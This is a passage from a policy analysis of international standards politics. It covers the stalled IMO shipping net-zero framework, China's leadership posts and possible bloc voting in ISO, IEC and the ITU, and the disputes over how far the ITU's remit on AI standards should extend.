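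In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to stop considering the framework and proposed rules that would not restrict any type of fuel, according to National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). Saudi Arabia, Russia, Iraq, Algeria and other oil producers asked for a consensus-based measure without penalties that took account of which fuels countries could afford and obtain. Nearly 100 delegations spoke at the committee meeting that began in April. MarineLink's *IMO Progresses Net Zero Framework* (2026) reported that the committee set up a working group and let members propose new amendments. The framework was still largely intact after another round of talks in September, according to Schuler's *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (2026).

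In November the working group ended without agreeing on a text. Several delegations now argued that Annex VI could not cover mandatory payments, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). The IMO's lawyers had earlier advised that the treaty could be used to require such payments if its parties agreed.

The second postponement did not require a roll-call vote. The special session was due to resume on 4 December, the day after the regular committee meeting was due to end. On the regular meeting's opening morning, the IMO extended it through 4 December. The special session stayed adjourned, and the regular committee could not adopt the framework because the IMO had circulated it to members for adoption only at the special session.

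The committee instead approved an outline for further negotiation. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes how it differs from the framework of April 2025:

| | Framework approved in April 2025 | Outline approved in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Two, rising from 4% to 30% and from 17% to 43% between 2028 and 2035 | One that later splits into two, with the figures and the date of the split undecided |
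| Ways to comply | Use cleaner fuel or buy credits | The same, or invest in projects to cut shipping emissions |
| Expected entry into force | 2027 | 2029 at the earliest |
| First year ships must comply | 2028 | 2030 at the earliest |

The investment option came from a group that included Saudi Arabia and Iraq. Under it, shipowners could invest in projects of their choice and earn a return, so a company might profit from missing its target. A delegate told Carbon Brief that small island states would be the last to benefit, because the money would go to commercially attractive projects. The text does include some language on supporting vulnerable countries.

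The original framework is technically still available, but Schuler considers its adoption increasingly unlikely (*IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again*, 2026). An alternative would have to be approved in April 2027 before it could be adopted in October, according to Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships*. Tonga warned that the new outline only postponed the main disputes to the next session. Tuvalu said it might go to the International Court of Justice.

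### When delay is the aim

Christiaan De Beukelaer, an academic who attended the October 2025 session, told ENGINE that those who sought the delay clearly intended to kill the framework. This was probably true of the United States, which has openly asked the IMO to drop the framework. It can't have been true of all 57 countries, since some had voted for the framework six months earlier. An adjournment can unite governments that want no rule, a weaker rule, or more time, without requiring them to agree on what should happen afterwards.

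Each year of delay is itself a gain for a government that wants no charge on emissions. Large ships last about 25 years, according to WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026), an Associated Press report. Owners who order conventional ships during the delay will therefore have a reason to resist strict rules long afterwards. World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) warns that countries may give up the framework's ambition for the sake of consensus. They had already done so twice, by dropping the levy in 2025 and reopening the targets in 2026, without winning over the United States or Saudi Arabia.

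The strongest opponents of the shipping charge preferred no charge at all, so delay put no pressure on them to concede. If a government would rather have no AI safety standard, more time to negotiate may likewise produce concessions only from the standard's supporters.

Delay has some drawbacks for opponents of a global rule. The EU already has its own regulation on ships' fuel, and the industry expects more regional rules if the IMO fails to adopt a global one. Before the December meeting, 107 shipping organisations asked governments to agree on a workable global framework, according to Schuler. Without one, a shipowner could pay extra for a cleaner fuel in one port and get no credit for it in the next.

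### Binding treaties and voluntary standards

The United States could stay out of the 2012 telecommunications treaty by not signing it, but it could not avoid the shipping charge as easily. Countries that apply MARPOL enforce it on foreign ships in their ports, including those from countries outside the treaty. American ships trading abroad would therefore have faced the rules, and American importers would have borne some of the cost. This gave Washington a strong reason to stop other countries from adopting the framework.

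New IP would have been voluntary even if the ITU had published it, so its opponents had less to fear from a single Recommendation and did not need to threaten sanctions. They mainly had to keep the ITU from endorsing a rival to the existing protocol, and they could do this before many companies or governments had a stake in New IP.

A voluntary AI standard would probably meet milder resistance than a treaty, at least until a large market made the standard compulsory. An AI treaty could provoke the kind of pressure used against the shipping charge, but only if it affected countries that stayed out. Otherwise, the states that host frontier developers could decline to sign, as the United States did in 2012, and let the others go ahead.

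## Counts of participation, leadership and votes

Claims about China's power in standards bodies mostly rest on counts of committee seats, leadership posts and proposals, which researchers can compile from public records. Researchers usually can't find out how each country voted in ISO and IEC, so they have to guess how much influence the seats and posts bring.

### Posts and seats in ISO and IEC

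The United States Studies Centre compiled its figures from annual reports, archived web pages, newspaper articles and reports by national bodies. Its ISO leadership series starts in 1998 and counts both committee secretariats and convenorships, which are working group leadership posts. Its IEC series starts in 2012 and counts only secretariats. The comparison group is the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries and do not include China.

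| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| ISO leadership posts held by China | 21 (1998) | 373 (2023) |
| ISO committees with China as a P-member | 465 (2005) | 763 (2024) |
| IEC secretariats held by China | 6 (2012) | 15 (2024) |
| OECD countries' share of ISO leadership posts | about 97% (1998) | 84% (2023) |
| Share of all other countries except China | 1% (1998) | 4.5% (2023) |

China overtook Japan, France and the UK between 2019 and 2022 and had the third-largest share of ISO posts in 2023. The last two rows imply a share of about 11.5%. China ranks only sixth in the IEC, well behind Germany with 38 secretariats and the United States with 27. The study's summary gives the growth in China's posts as "between five and 17 times", but the IEC figures show a rise of two and a half times.

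Germany, the United States and the UK have all lost ISO posts, mostly since about 2015. The United States has also left some committees, while other large Western countries have joined more. US export rules may have contributed to the US decline, because they forced American delegates to withdraw from work on some standards when blacklisted Chinese organisations took part. The Commerce Department tried to fix this with a new rule in 2022.

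The study compares each country's posts with its patents and scientific articles. On both measures, China has fewer posts than its output would predict, and Germany has more. Chinese subsidies may inflate the output figures, but the comparison is still a reasonable answer to the complaint that China has more than its share of posts.

The totals weight all posts equally, so leading a working group on pipe fittings counts as much as leading one on AI. No combined figures show which technologies each country's posts cover. A P-member may send one delegate or five. Experts' nationality can also mislead, because a multinational company may pay for experts on several countries' delegations.

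### Who becomes a chair

A chair who works for a Chinese company does not necessarily follow its wishes. Baron and Kanevskaia (2021), in *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations*, asked whether people become chairs because of who they are or who they work for. They studied the IETF and 3GPP, which writes standards for mobile networks. Their data cover 43,209 people, with 310,685 records of meeting attendance and 19,022 records of who chaired the meetings.

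Personal experience and expertise mattered most for becoming a chair in both the IETF and 3GPP. Working for a leading company also improved a person's chances in the IETF but had no significant effect in 3GPP. This is surprising, because people attend 3GPP as representatives of companies, while anyone can take part in the IETF. If chairs owe their posts mainly to their own reputation, they have some reason to protect it when their employer wants a favour.

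Baron and Kanevskaia report in *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* that the Chinese share of working-group chairs in the IETF, 3GPP and the IEEE's Wi-Fi group is well below the Chinese share of attendees. Westerners are still a large majority of attendees.

In recent years Huawei has sent more people to each of the three bodies than any other company. Like other large companies, it holds a disproportionate share of the chairs. It has also recruited far more people with previous experience in standards bodies than its competitors have. Experience is the best predictor of who becomes a chair, so Baron and Kanevskaia expect Huawei to gain more of these posts.

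Whether a country's leadership in standards bodies appears to be growing or shrinking can depend on which positions are counted. According to figures that ANSI submitted to the US government, the number of ISO and IEC secretariats held by China fell from 88 to 75 between 2019 and 2020, while its number of chairs and vice-chairs rose from 73 to 75.

### The argument for a Chinese bloc

Many American policy writers think that leadership posts in standards bodies already give China power over decisions. In *Stacking the Deck*, a report for the Asia Society Policy Institute, Russel and Berger argue that China has become much better at getting its own proposals approved and resisting those it dislikes. They attribute this partly to lobbying for key jobs in the standards bodies. They also point to the Digital Silk Road, the part of China's Belt and Road programme that exports telecoms networks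 and other technology.

The Los Angeles Times op-ed *How the West could win a technological ‘shadow war’ with China* (2020) argued that chairmanships let Beijing set the agenda. Experts quoted in Defense One's *China Wants to Write the Tech Rules for 5G* (2021) said that China was filling standards bodies with people who put national loyalty ahead of sound practice. Senator Chris Coons warned in a proposed amendment to a Senate bill that a growing Chinese presence could increase the risk of "block-voting".

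A bloc would also need votes from other countries, and China might get them from its partners. By mid-2019 it had signed standardization agreements with 49 countries and regions along the Belt and Road. According to DFRLab (2026), a research group at the Atlantic Council, the Digital Silk Road has moved since 2023 beyond cables and networks towards standards, training and diplomacy on AI governance, mainly with countries in the Global South. If 12 of China's partners sat on SC 42 and joined it in voting against a draft, the 13 votes could block the draft in a ballot of all 48 P-members.

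In a policy note for the Trump administration, the Asia Society proposed that the United States form a "Standards Alliance" with Japan, South Korea, Germany and the UK to coordinate proposals and adopt "unified voting strategies". The five countries would have five of the 13 votes needed in SC 42. The alliance could make it harder to object when China organises its partners in the same way.

### Seats, proposals and votes

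China has at most one vote in any committee, however many seats it holds. At the November 2025 plenary of JTC 1 in Chengdu, 29 of the 100 or so delegates were Chinese, according to SESEC, a European project that follows standardization in China. The achievements the Chinese delegation listed there included several re-elected convenors, a new group on brain-like computing and various liaison posts, but few of these achievements directly change a standard.

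The same meeting showed that a chair can't always settle a committee's scope. A Chinese expert chairs the subcommittee on brain-computer interfaces, but Japan, the United States and the UK questioned its scope, and a group within the subcommittee will now try to clarify it.

Many of the countries that might join a Chinese bloc don't have committee seats. Outside the OECD and China, the average country takes an active part in less than 2% of the IEC's committees, or about four of the 216. These countries could still vote on drafts without a seat. Iran is an exception, having added 149 ISO committee positions since 2017. The United States Studies Centre could not explain the increase, and the figure doesn't show whether Iran votes with China.

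The number of proposals is an even weaker measure of influence. Chinese companies' share of contributions to ITU standards rose from 4% in 2002 to 55% in 2021, but ITU participants complained to the US government about dozens of "low-quality proposals" that made it hard for committees to work. *A New "Great Game?"* (2022), Exovera's study of Chinese influence for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), found that official Chinese documents measure success largely by numbers, such as posts held and international standards led. China's subsidies for submitting proposals may also partly explain the count.

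Exovera found that China dominated the ITU by volume, while no country had comparable dominance in ISO. It could not tell whether the resulting standards favoured China at others' expense. The United States Studies Centre thinks Chinese influence in the ITU is real and attributes it to the ITU's looser procedures. Under the alternative approval process, a large number of proposals could get through because other members lack the time to read them all during the four-week last call.

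Another common reply is that companies from the same country often oppose each other. At the IETF, for example, Microsoft and AOL brought rival instant-messaging proposals, and Cisco clashed with two American start-ups over wireless access points. This is less reassuring about China, because so many of its participants in these industry bodies work for Huawei that the government would have fewer companies to persuade if it wanted a common position.

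The Atlantic Council's *Standardizing the future* (2021), based on interviews and data about the members of standards bodies, found no current cause for concern about unfair Chinese influence. The US-China Business Council's *China in International Standards Setting* went further, saying that China's growing role had brought the bodies "immense value". The council represents American companies that do business in China, which have a commercial interest in keeping the two countries' standards compatible.

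The counts are probably better evidence of who can shape a standard than of who can block one. A country that sits on 763 committees will hear about most proposals early, which should help it even if it never organises a bloc. Blocking takes a dozen or so like-minded national bodies, and the number of seats China holds cannot show whether those bodies exist.

### How commercial stakes slow agreement

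Standards can also take longer because companies have more money at stake. Simcoe measured this for the IETF from 1993 to 2003, as the internet became commercial, in *Standard Setting Committees* (2010; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012).

Simcoe measured commercial interest by the "suit-to-beard" ratio, his name for the share of email domains on a working group's mailing list that ended in .com or .net. Simply comparing how long commercial and academic groups took would be misleading, since the commercial groups might have had harder technical problems. But IETF groups also publish informational and experimental documents, which go through the same process as standards but don't receive the IETF's endorsement, so companies have little reason to fight over them. If commercial groups were slow only because their technology was difficult, both their standards and these other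 documents should have taken longer.

Standards took about 4.5 days longer for each additional percentage point of commercial participation, while the other documents took about 3.3 days less. The difference of 7.8 days is Simcoe's estimate of the delay caused by conflict over who would gain. Commercial participation rose by 30 points during the 1990s, which implies a delay of about eight months for a typical standard. The average standard took a little over two years.

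The size of the effect is uncertain. The estimate from standards alone is 4.2 days per point, or about four months in all. A second estimate, meant to correct for controversial drafts that authors gave up trying to make into standards, is 12.3 days per point, or about a year in all. The comparison also assumes that nobody has a stake in the informational documents, which can't be entirely true.

In the same comparison with other documents, standards from universities and nonprofits took three to six months longer. Simcoe suggests that these groups had less to offer in a compromise because they couldn't trade patent licences or favours on other standards. A university or public institute that proposes a safety test for AI models might have the same difficulty negotiating with large developers.

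The IETF has no national votes, so the study can't show how coalitions of states behave. It suggests that an AI standard with a lot of money at stake would probably be slow even if no government tried to obstruct it, so a late draft is weak evidence of a blocking coalition.

### How to measure bloc voting

The United States Studies Centre found that ISO and IEC do not publish how countries voted over time or which proposals each country made. Vote totals occasionally become public. In 2006, for example, China's wireless security standard, WAPI, got only eight votes, so at most seven other countries sided with China. That vote took place years before the Belt and Road programme began, and a single ballot can't show a lasting pattern.

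The most useful data would be each national body's vote on every ballot, including abstentions and the comments that came with it. Even then, a high rate of agreement could be misleading because most drafts pass easily. Suppose two countries each vote yes on 90% of drafts for their own reasons. They will both vote yes 81% of the time and both vote no 1% of the time, so they will agree on 82% of ballots by chance. A common statistic, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

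κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two countries agree on 85% of ballots, κ is 0.17, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If they each vote yes on half of a set of contested ballots, chance agreement is 50%, and the same 85% agreement gives a κ of 0.70. Researchers would need to concentrate on contested ballots, but any one committee may have few of them.

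Two countries may also vote alike because they have similar industries. To test for Chinese influence, researchers could check whether countries that signed a standardization agreement with China voted with it more often afterwards. They would compare the change with that in similar countries that didn't sign, much as Simcoe compared standards with other documents. Near-identical comments from several national bodies would be further evidence of coordination. Knowing who employs the experts and pays their travel costs would also help.

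The United States Studies Centre recommends that standards bodies publish more data on votes and proposals, but it accepts that some privacy protects experts from pressure. The 2025 shipping vote shows why that privacy matters, because the United States could see which countries had defied it. ISO and IEC could publish votes after a delay of several years. Researchers could then look for blocs, and a government that wanted to punish countries for their votes would learn of them too late to affect the ballot.

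## The record on AI in the ITU and the UN General Assembly

Some governments want the ITU to write standards for the safety and trustworthiness of AI in general, while others want to confine it to AI used in telecommunications. Those that prefer the narrower role largely prevailed at the October 2024 assembly in New Delhi, which set the work programme of ITU-T, the ITU's standardization sector, through 2028.

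### Resolution 101

Resolution 101, the assembly's resolution on AI, grew out of proposals from the Asia-Pacific regional group, the RCC, and Australia, Canada and the United States acting jointly. Several proposals would have given ITU-T a broad role in AI standards, according to the Internet Society's *ITU World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly 2024 (WTSA-24)* (2024), but the final text did not. DNSRF adds that negotiators blocked attempts to make ITU-T work on AI safety and trustworthiness, and to create a working group on AI under the ITU Council, the 48 states that govern the organisation between its main conferences.

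An ITU resolution opens with a preamble that gives background and reasons, then sets out instructions. The table compares what some delegations wanted with the adopted text of ITU's *Resolution 101* (2024). "ICTs" are information and communication technologies.

| What some delegations wanted | What the resolution provides |
|---|---|
| A broad role in AI standards | It tells study groups to "continue work on applying AI to telecommunications/ICTs", within their mandates |
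| Work on AI safety and trustworthiness | The preamble mentions trustworthiness twice, but the instructions do not |
| A Council working group on AI | It invites members to take part in an existing Council group on the information society and development goals |

The instructions list reliability and security among the topics study groups can cover, so some safety questions remain in scope when AI runs part of a network. A general test of whether a model could help someone make a weapon would be much harder to fit within that scope. The preamble also notes that many other organisations are writing AI standards, which opponents of a wider ITU role can quote.

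Supporters of a wider role can also use the preamble. The Internet Society points out that delegates can later cite a preamble to justify new work, even though a preamble doesn't require any. The same assembly told several study groups, including the one on security, to coordinate their discussions of "trust" and "trustworthiness" and report to ITU-T's advisory group, where the dispute could easily resurface.

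The governments that wanted a narrow role had the stronger bargaining position because they did not need a resolution. ITU-T was already working on AI in networks and could have continued without one. Governments that wanted work on AI safety needed a resolution instructing ITU-T to do it. It probably also helped that Australia, Canada and the United States had brought their own proposal. DNSRF thinks supporters of an open internet did well in New Delhi partly because they proposed wording as well as resisting it, which gave them something to trade. It also credits young delegates from South Africa and Brazil, who steered the AI resolution through the talks.

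The assembly went further on the metaverse. All six regional groups brought proposals, and an ITU group led by Asia-Pacific states, including China and South Korea, had already done a lot of research and preparatory work. Delegates therefore argued mainly about which part of ITU-T should take on the work. They put the advisory group in charge of coordinating it, so that no single study group or chair could control it. A coalition that wants the ITU to take up a new AI subject may do better to start with preparatory work than with a resolution.

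Alignments in New Delhi varied by resolution. Canales and Kumar (2024), in *Internet fragmentation risks averted (for now). Reflections on a mostly positive WTSA-24*, report that on some resolutions the African, Asian and Arab groups, or larger members such as China, India, Saudi Arabia and Egypt, sided with Russia and prolonged the talks. Canales and Kumar attended for Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation, and found China less dominant than Russia. The Internet Society's *Defending the Internet at the World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly 2024 (WTSA-24)* reports that the assembly did not approve China's proposal for a study group to take up Web 3.0, a loose term for internet services built on blockchains.

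### What the study groups do anyway

ITU-T has done a great deal of work on AI despite Resolution 101. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) counts more than 470 AI standards and related publications. The figure includes unfinished documents, so it overstates the number of standards usable today.

Much of this work clearly concerns telecommunications, such as using machine learning to balance the load on a network. Other projects are close to the limits of the resolution:

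- The security study group is working on threats to AI agents, ways of establishing trust in them, and identity management for them. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks with some independence.
- The study group on future networks is developing a framework for benchmarking generative AI in telecommunications.
- The multimedia study group has more than 150 AI-related Recommendations and has started a group on "embodied" AI, which covers robots and similar machines.
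- Another study group has a new standard for assessing the environmental impact of AI systems.

A trust framework for AI agents in a phone network might work as well for agents elsewhere. ITU-T has also approved Recommendation F.748.44 on assessing foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers use to build other products. A coalition that keeps a subject out of the assembly's resolution therefore still has to watch the proposals companies bring to the study groups.

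The best-known dispute over such proposals concerns facial recognition. In December 2019 the Financial Times reported, citing leaked documents, that the Chinese companies ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video monitoring. Critics said the drafts went beyond technical specifications into policy, and that few human rights or data protection specialists attended the meetings. Governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt ITU standards as national policy, so a Recommendation could help Chinese suppliers sell there.

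During a four-week last call, a ministry that follows only a few study groups may miss a proposal on video monitoring, especially if its title calls it a standard for street lighting or city management. As with New IP, rejecting a draft would deny the technology official endorsement but would not stop the companies from selling it.

### A vote on who leads

The New Delhi assembly also voted on who would lead the study groups, though members normally settle these posts by consensus. Russia had blocked North American and European nominees in response to those regions' support for Ukraine and opposition to Russian candidates. According to Canales and Kumar, many states doubted that Russia could handle ITU-T discussions neutrally while the war continued.

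European and North American candidates averaged 82 of 92 votes and won all their posts. Russian candidates averaged 42 of 94 and won none, DNSRF reports. A majority required 48 votes, so they fell only six short on average.

Many countries also seem not to have treated the vote as a choice between two camps. If the same 94 or so delegations took part throughout, at least 30 of them must have supported both a typical Western candidate and a typical Russian one. These countries may have wanted every region to get its share of the posts. Neither Western governments nor Russia could count on their support in a dispute over the content of an AI standard.

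Only about half of the ITU's 194 member states voted, so turnout is important to any coalition. With 94 states voting, getting ten more friendly delegations to attend could help as much as winning over several opponents.

### AI at the Doha conference

The ITU's highest decision-making body is the Plenipotentiary Conference. Member states meet there every four years to elect the leadership, agree a budget and revise the resolutions that guide the whole organisation. The 2022 conference in Bucharest adopted Resolution 214, which covers AI in telecommunications and ICTs across all the ITU's sectors, while Resolution 101 applies only to ITU-T. The next conference, in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026, was therefore a chance to widen the ITU's role in AI, which the New Delhi assembly had kept narrow.

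Opponents of a wider ITU role prepared for this. *Why the Next UN Tech Election Matters*, an article from the Washington think tank CEPA, forecast decisions in Doha about extending the ITU's remit on the internet, cybersecurity and AI, and called on the United States and Europe to unite against new attempts to extend it. The Internet Society took a milder position on AI, supporting studies by the ITU that stayed within its technical remit and did not duplicate work elsewhere.

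The United States proposed no change to any part of the ITU's founding treaties, the Constitution and the Convention, and argued that revising resolutions was a better way to change policy. Leaving the treaties unchanged favours a narrow role for the ITU in AI, because the Constitution defines the ITU's purposes and was written for telecommunications. Opponents of a resolution that gave the ITU a large role in AI safety could object that it went beyond those purposes.

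European governments took a similar view of the mandate. The Council of the EU's *ITU's plenipotentiærkonference 2026* (2026), the Danish text of the EU's agreed positions, supports an ITU that keeps to its mandate and avoids overlapping with other organisations. On AI, it backs continued work with other UN agencies on trustworthy, human-centred uses of AI for sustainable development. It also says the EU will try to keep the ITU's results consistent with relevant regulatory frameworks, and mentions the AI Act. An ITU text that conflicted with the Act would be awkward for European governments, which would have to apply EU law whatever the ITU recommended.

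Regional groups narrow down proposals before a conference begins. CEPT, the group of European telecommunications administrations, generally approves a common proposal only if at least ten members intend to sign it and no more than six oppose it (CEPT, 2026). Seven European governments can therefore usually block a common European proposal, although its supporters can still submit it themselves. By the end of April 2026, CEPT had agreed on only three common proposals. All three would leave existing resolutions unchanged, and none concerned AI. *European Preparations for PP-26* (Mattsson and von der Emden, 2026) listed AI among the subjects on which Europe saw common ground for working with other regions.

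The Doha conference reached consensus on its priorities. For AI, according to IT-Online, these were to promote secure and interoperable use, support international standards and best practices for "more efficient, resilient" ICTs, and help developing countries build skills. The wording on standards resembles that of Resolution 101 in focusing on improving communications technology, and it does not mention testing frontier models or judging whether they are safe. Governments that wanted a larger role still got support for AI standards and a promise of training.

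States can limit the ITU's role by restricting its budget, without disputing its mandate. Before the conference, the ITU's secretariat asked for more funding for its AI work, including its summits. The EU's positions included zero nominal growth in the contributory unit, the amount used to calculate member states' payments. Without extra money, the ITU's training and conferences would probably suffer more than its standards work, because study group members pay for their own experts.

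### Who won the elections in Doha

Member states re-elected the American candidate, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, as ITU Secretary-General with 164 of 173 votes, despite American opposition to a wider mandate (Business News This Week, *ITU Member States re-elect Doreen Bogdan-Martin as Secretary-General*, 2026). The Trump administration had backed her in February while promising to fight any move to make the ITU an internet regulator (Convergencialatina, *United States to fight ITU move to become internet regulator*, 2026). Her victory did not amount to a vote for the American view of the mandate, because a Secretary-General carries out what the members decide and Bogdan-Martin has expanded the ITU's AI programmes.

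Members also elected a new Council, which does not include Russia. Azerbaijan, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania hold the five seats for Eastern Europe and northern Asia, according to Business News This Week's *ITU elects members of ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board* (2026). But China, India, Saudi Arabia and Egypt, the four countries that sided with Russia on some texts in New Delhi, all have seats. African and Asian-Pacific states hold a majority, 26 of the 48 seats, but they include Australia, Japan and South Korea, which are unlikely to vote with China on AI. A proposal for a Council working group on AI would therefore still need support from other regions or from countries that have not taken a side.

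### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly does not write technical standards, but its votes show which governments agree about international work on AI. In 2024 it adopted two resolutions without a vote, an American one on safe, secure and trustworthy AI and a Chinese one on helping countries build AI capacity. They were easy to support because the American resolution dealt with non-military AI and neither resolution created a regulator. Resolution 101 cites both in its preamble.

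In August 2025 the Assembly, again without a vote, created a scientific panel on AI and an annual discussion among governments called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. But when the Assembly voted in February 2026 on appointing the panel's members, the United States and Paraguay alone voted against. The American delegation argued that the panel overreached the UN's mandate and that the UN should not dictate AI governance.

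The vote left the United States almost alone. European governments that agree with it about the ITU's mandate did not vote against the panel, and the EU's positions for Doha promised to defend the UN framework that produced the panel. These positions are fairly consistent, because a panel that assesses evidence need not compete with ISO or the IETF, while an ITU committee writing AI safety standards probably would. The United States could therefore find many more allies against an ITU standard than the Assembly vote suggests.

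Alignments on AI also vary with the subject. In December 2024, only Russia and North Korea voted against a resolution on military AI. Nearly everyone was on the same side in that vote and the one on the panel, so a standards committee couldn't use either to predict how most countries would vote on a test method. Closer votes would be more useful for finding blocs. Even then, foreign ministries cast the votes in the Assembly, not the national bodies that vote in ISO and IEC.

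The panel started work despite American opposition. It met online on 3 March 2026 and planned its first in-person meeting for April in Madrid. The ITU helps run both the panel and the Global Dialogue, along with UNESCO and the UN's technology office. This gives the ITU's secretariat a part in AI policy discussions that go well beyond telecommunications, while the ITU's members have kept ITU-T to a narrower mandate. The panel could influence standards indirectly, for instance by recommending that governments use a particular kind of evaluation.

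### American and Chinese policy

Since July 2025 the Trump administration has been suspicious of most international AI governance. America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published that month, named the ITU among the international bodies that had proposed AI frameworks or strategies. It said that too many of these efforts promoted burdensome rules or vague codes of conduct, or had been influenced by Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

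The Action Plan directed American officials to use the country's position in standards bodies to promote innovation and counter authoritarian influence, rather than to leave those bodies. This helps explain why the United States opposed the UN panel but still brought proposals to Doha and campaigned for an American Secretary-General. By staying in the ITU, the United States can object to a draft before a study group approves it.

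China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai, three days after the American plan. It supports the UN as the main forum and calls for the ITU, ISO and IEC to help write standards on safety and other subjects. Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. Chinese officials present the plan as a way to share AI with developing countries and keep a few countries or companies from monopolising it.

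A new organisation could help China avoid the opposition it meets in the ITU. The organisation could start with countries that already want Chinese technology and training, and it would have no history of disputes over the internet. If it wrote standards and opened its membership to all WTO members, it might pass the openness test from the tuna case. But the United States and many of its allies would probably stay out, and without them its standards would have less influence on large Western markets. China also has good reason to keep working through the ITU, where its companies already submit more proposals than anyone else's.

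### The argument for a larger ITU role

The best argument for giving the ITU more work on AI is that nearly every country has a vote there, while SC 42 has only 48 participating members. A government with no large AI company may still have to decide which AI systems its hospitals can buy, so it can reasonably want a say in how those systems are tested. Industry-led bodies are open to its experts in principle, but it may have nobody to send and no company willing to pay.

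The ITU already trains officials from many of these countries. One course on AI governance began in Geneva with participants from 33 countries, and a Japan-funded project trained 253 people from 16 countries in 2025. The ITU's AI for Good programme, which presents practical uses of AI, held its 2025 summit alongside an information-society meeting, and the two events together drew more than 11,000 people from 169 countries.

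Developing countries have used the ITU to ask for more of this help. In November 2025, Egypt, Kuwait, South Africa and six other African states submitted the *Draft New Resolution on AI for Development* (2025) to the ITU's development conference in Azerbaijan. The conference adopted an Egyptian-led resolution on AI after more than ten days of negotiations and 12 formal sessions, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development*. Under the resolution, the ITU's development sector is to provide technical assistance and training, especially for poorer countries.

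The ITU can help developing countries without writing AI safety standards. The EU supports its work on AI for development, and the Doha conference agreed by consensus to more training. The ITU could, for example, teach a country how to use a standard that ISO had written. This would not satisfy governments that want to influence the standard itself, and these governments have the strongest case for widening the ITU's mandate.

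A vote is also of limited use to a country without specialists. If a few large countries and companies wrote most of the text, the other members might only be able to accept or object to it.

### The argument against

Critics mainly worry that a larger role for the ITU would lead to duplication and state control. SC 42 already writes general AI standards, and the IETF handles internet protocols. If the ITU wrote another standard for testing AI models, developers might have to run two sets of tests, and governments could choose whichever standard was easier on their own companies. A second standard is only useful if it covers something the first leaves out or serves countries whose needs the first doesn't address.

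The ITU has responded to overlaps with other standards bodies by working with them. It has worked with ISO, IEC and the IEEE on a database of more than 800 AI standards and publications, and has helped produce two papers on standards for detecting deepfakes. In December 2025 the second International AI Standards Summit, held in Seoul, adopted a statement on developing AI standards. These efforts make overlaps easier to find, but they don't determine which organisation should give up a project when two want it.

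Only governments vote in the ITU, which raises worries about state control. Before the New Delhi assembly, Canales and Kumar feared that a larger ITU role in AI would move decisions into closed talks between governments. They also see China and India using ITU-T to promote their national standards. A government that wants to monitor its population could support a standard that builds surveillance into a product, and civil society groups could not vote against it. Democratic governments could object, but they might miss the draft or decide that the issue was not worth a dispute with a trading partner.

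Some of the critics have interests of their own. The Internet Society funds the IETF, which would lose influence if governments moved internet standards to the ITU. American officials want to protect American companies, which are well placed in industry-led bodies. These interests don't make the critics' arguments wrong, but a government without such companies may be less worried about the ITU.

A larger ITU role also would not give its members much power over frontier developers. The United States could delay a safety standard it opposed and then refuse to use it. Chinese developers might ignore the standard too, and then it would affect frontier developers only if enough countries required products to meet it before they could be sold.

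## The record on AI in ISO/IEC and the European standards bodies

No public record shows a bloc of states voting down an AI standard in ISO or IEC. The publicly known disputes among members of SC 42, the joint subcommittee for AI, ended with either an approved text or a separate European one. The most serious conflict set the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, against ISO and IEC over standards that the EU needs for its AI Act.

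### SC 42 since 2017

JTC 1 unanimously approved the creation of SC 42 at a meeting in Russia and appointed Wael Diab, an American, as chair in the same resolution, according to IEC's *Establishment of a new subcommittee on Artificial intelligence* (2017). ANSI, the American national body, supplied the committee manager, and the committee held its first meeting in Beijing in April 2018, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024). By the end of Diab's current term, Americans will have run the committee for about ten years.

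ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 has grown quickly. Its *SC 42 Chair Summary of Plenary Outcomes* (2024) listed 37 P-members, 23 O-members and 20 published documents. By November 2025 it had 51 P-members, 26 O-members and 82 documents published or in development, according to Hennessy and Mügge in *European standardization in flux* (2026). Other counts give 48 P-members, but under either count, 13 negative votes would defeat a draft if every P-member voted.

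Indiplomacy (2026) reported that more than 250 experts from over 35 countries attended the committee's April 2026 plenary in Singapore, so some participating members (P-members) probably sent nobody.

Organisations without a vote can also take part as liaisons. ISO lists the European Commission, Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation among those in SC 42. National bodies decide whom to admit, and some other ISO and IEC committees have turned the trade unions away, as Hennessy and Mügge note.

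### How Chinese companies prepare

The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) runs the secretariat of the Chinese national committee that mirrors SC 42. By December 2025 more than 100 of the mirror committee's experts had registered in SC 42, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025). They lead two of SC 42's five working groups, on data and on computational approaches. They had also led work on six published documents and were leading work on five more.

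In April 2026 CESI invited more than 30 senior people from companies and research institutes to a meeting on international AI standards. Officials from the industry ministry, the commerce ministry and the market regulator also attended. Huawei reported on SC 42, Alibaba reported on the IETF, and a research academy reported on the ITU, according to SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026). Chinese companies can therefore compare what is happening in several bodies and settle a position early, which the American firms in Büthe and Mattli's survey found hard to do. But the meeting was partly about the companies' weaknesses, including poor coordination between their products and their standards work.

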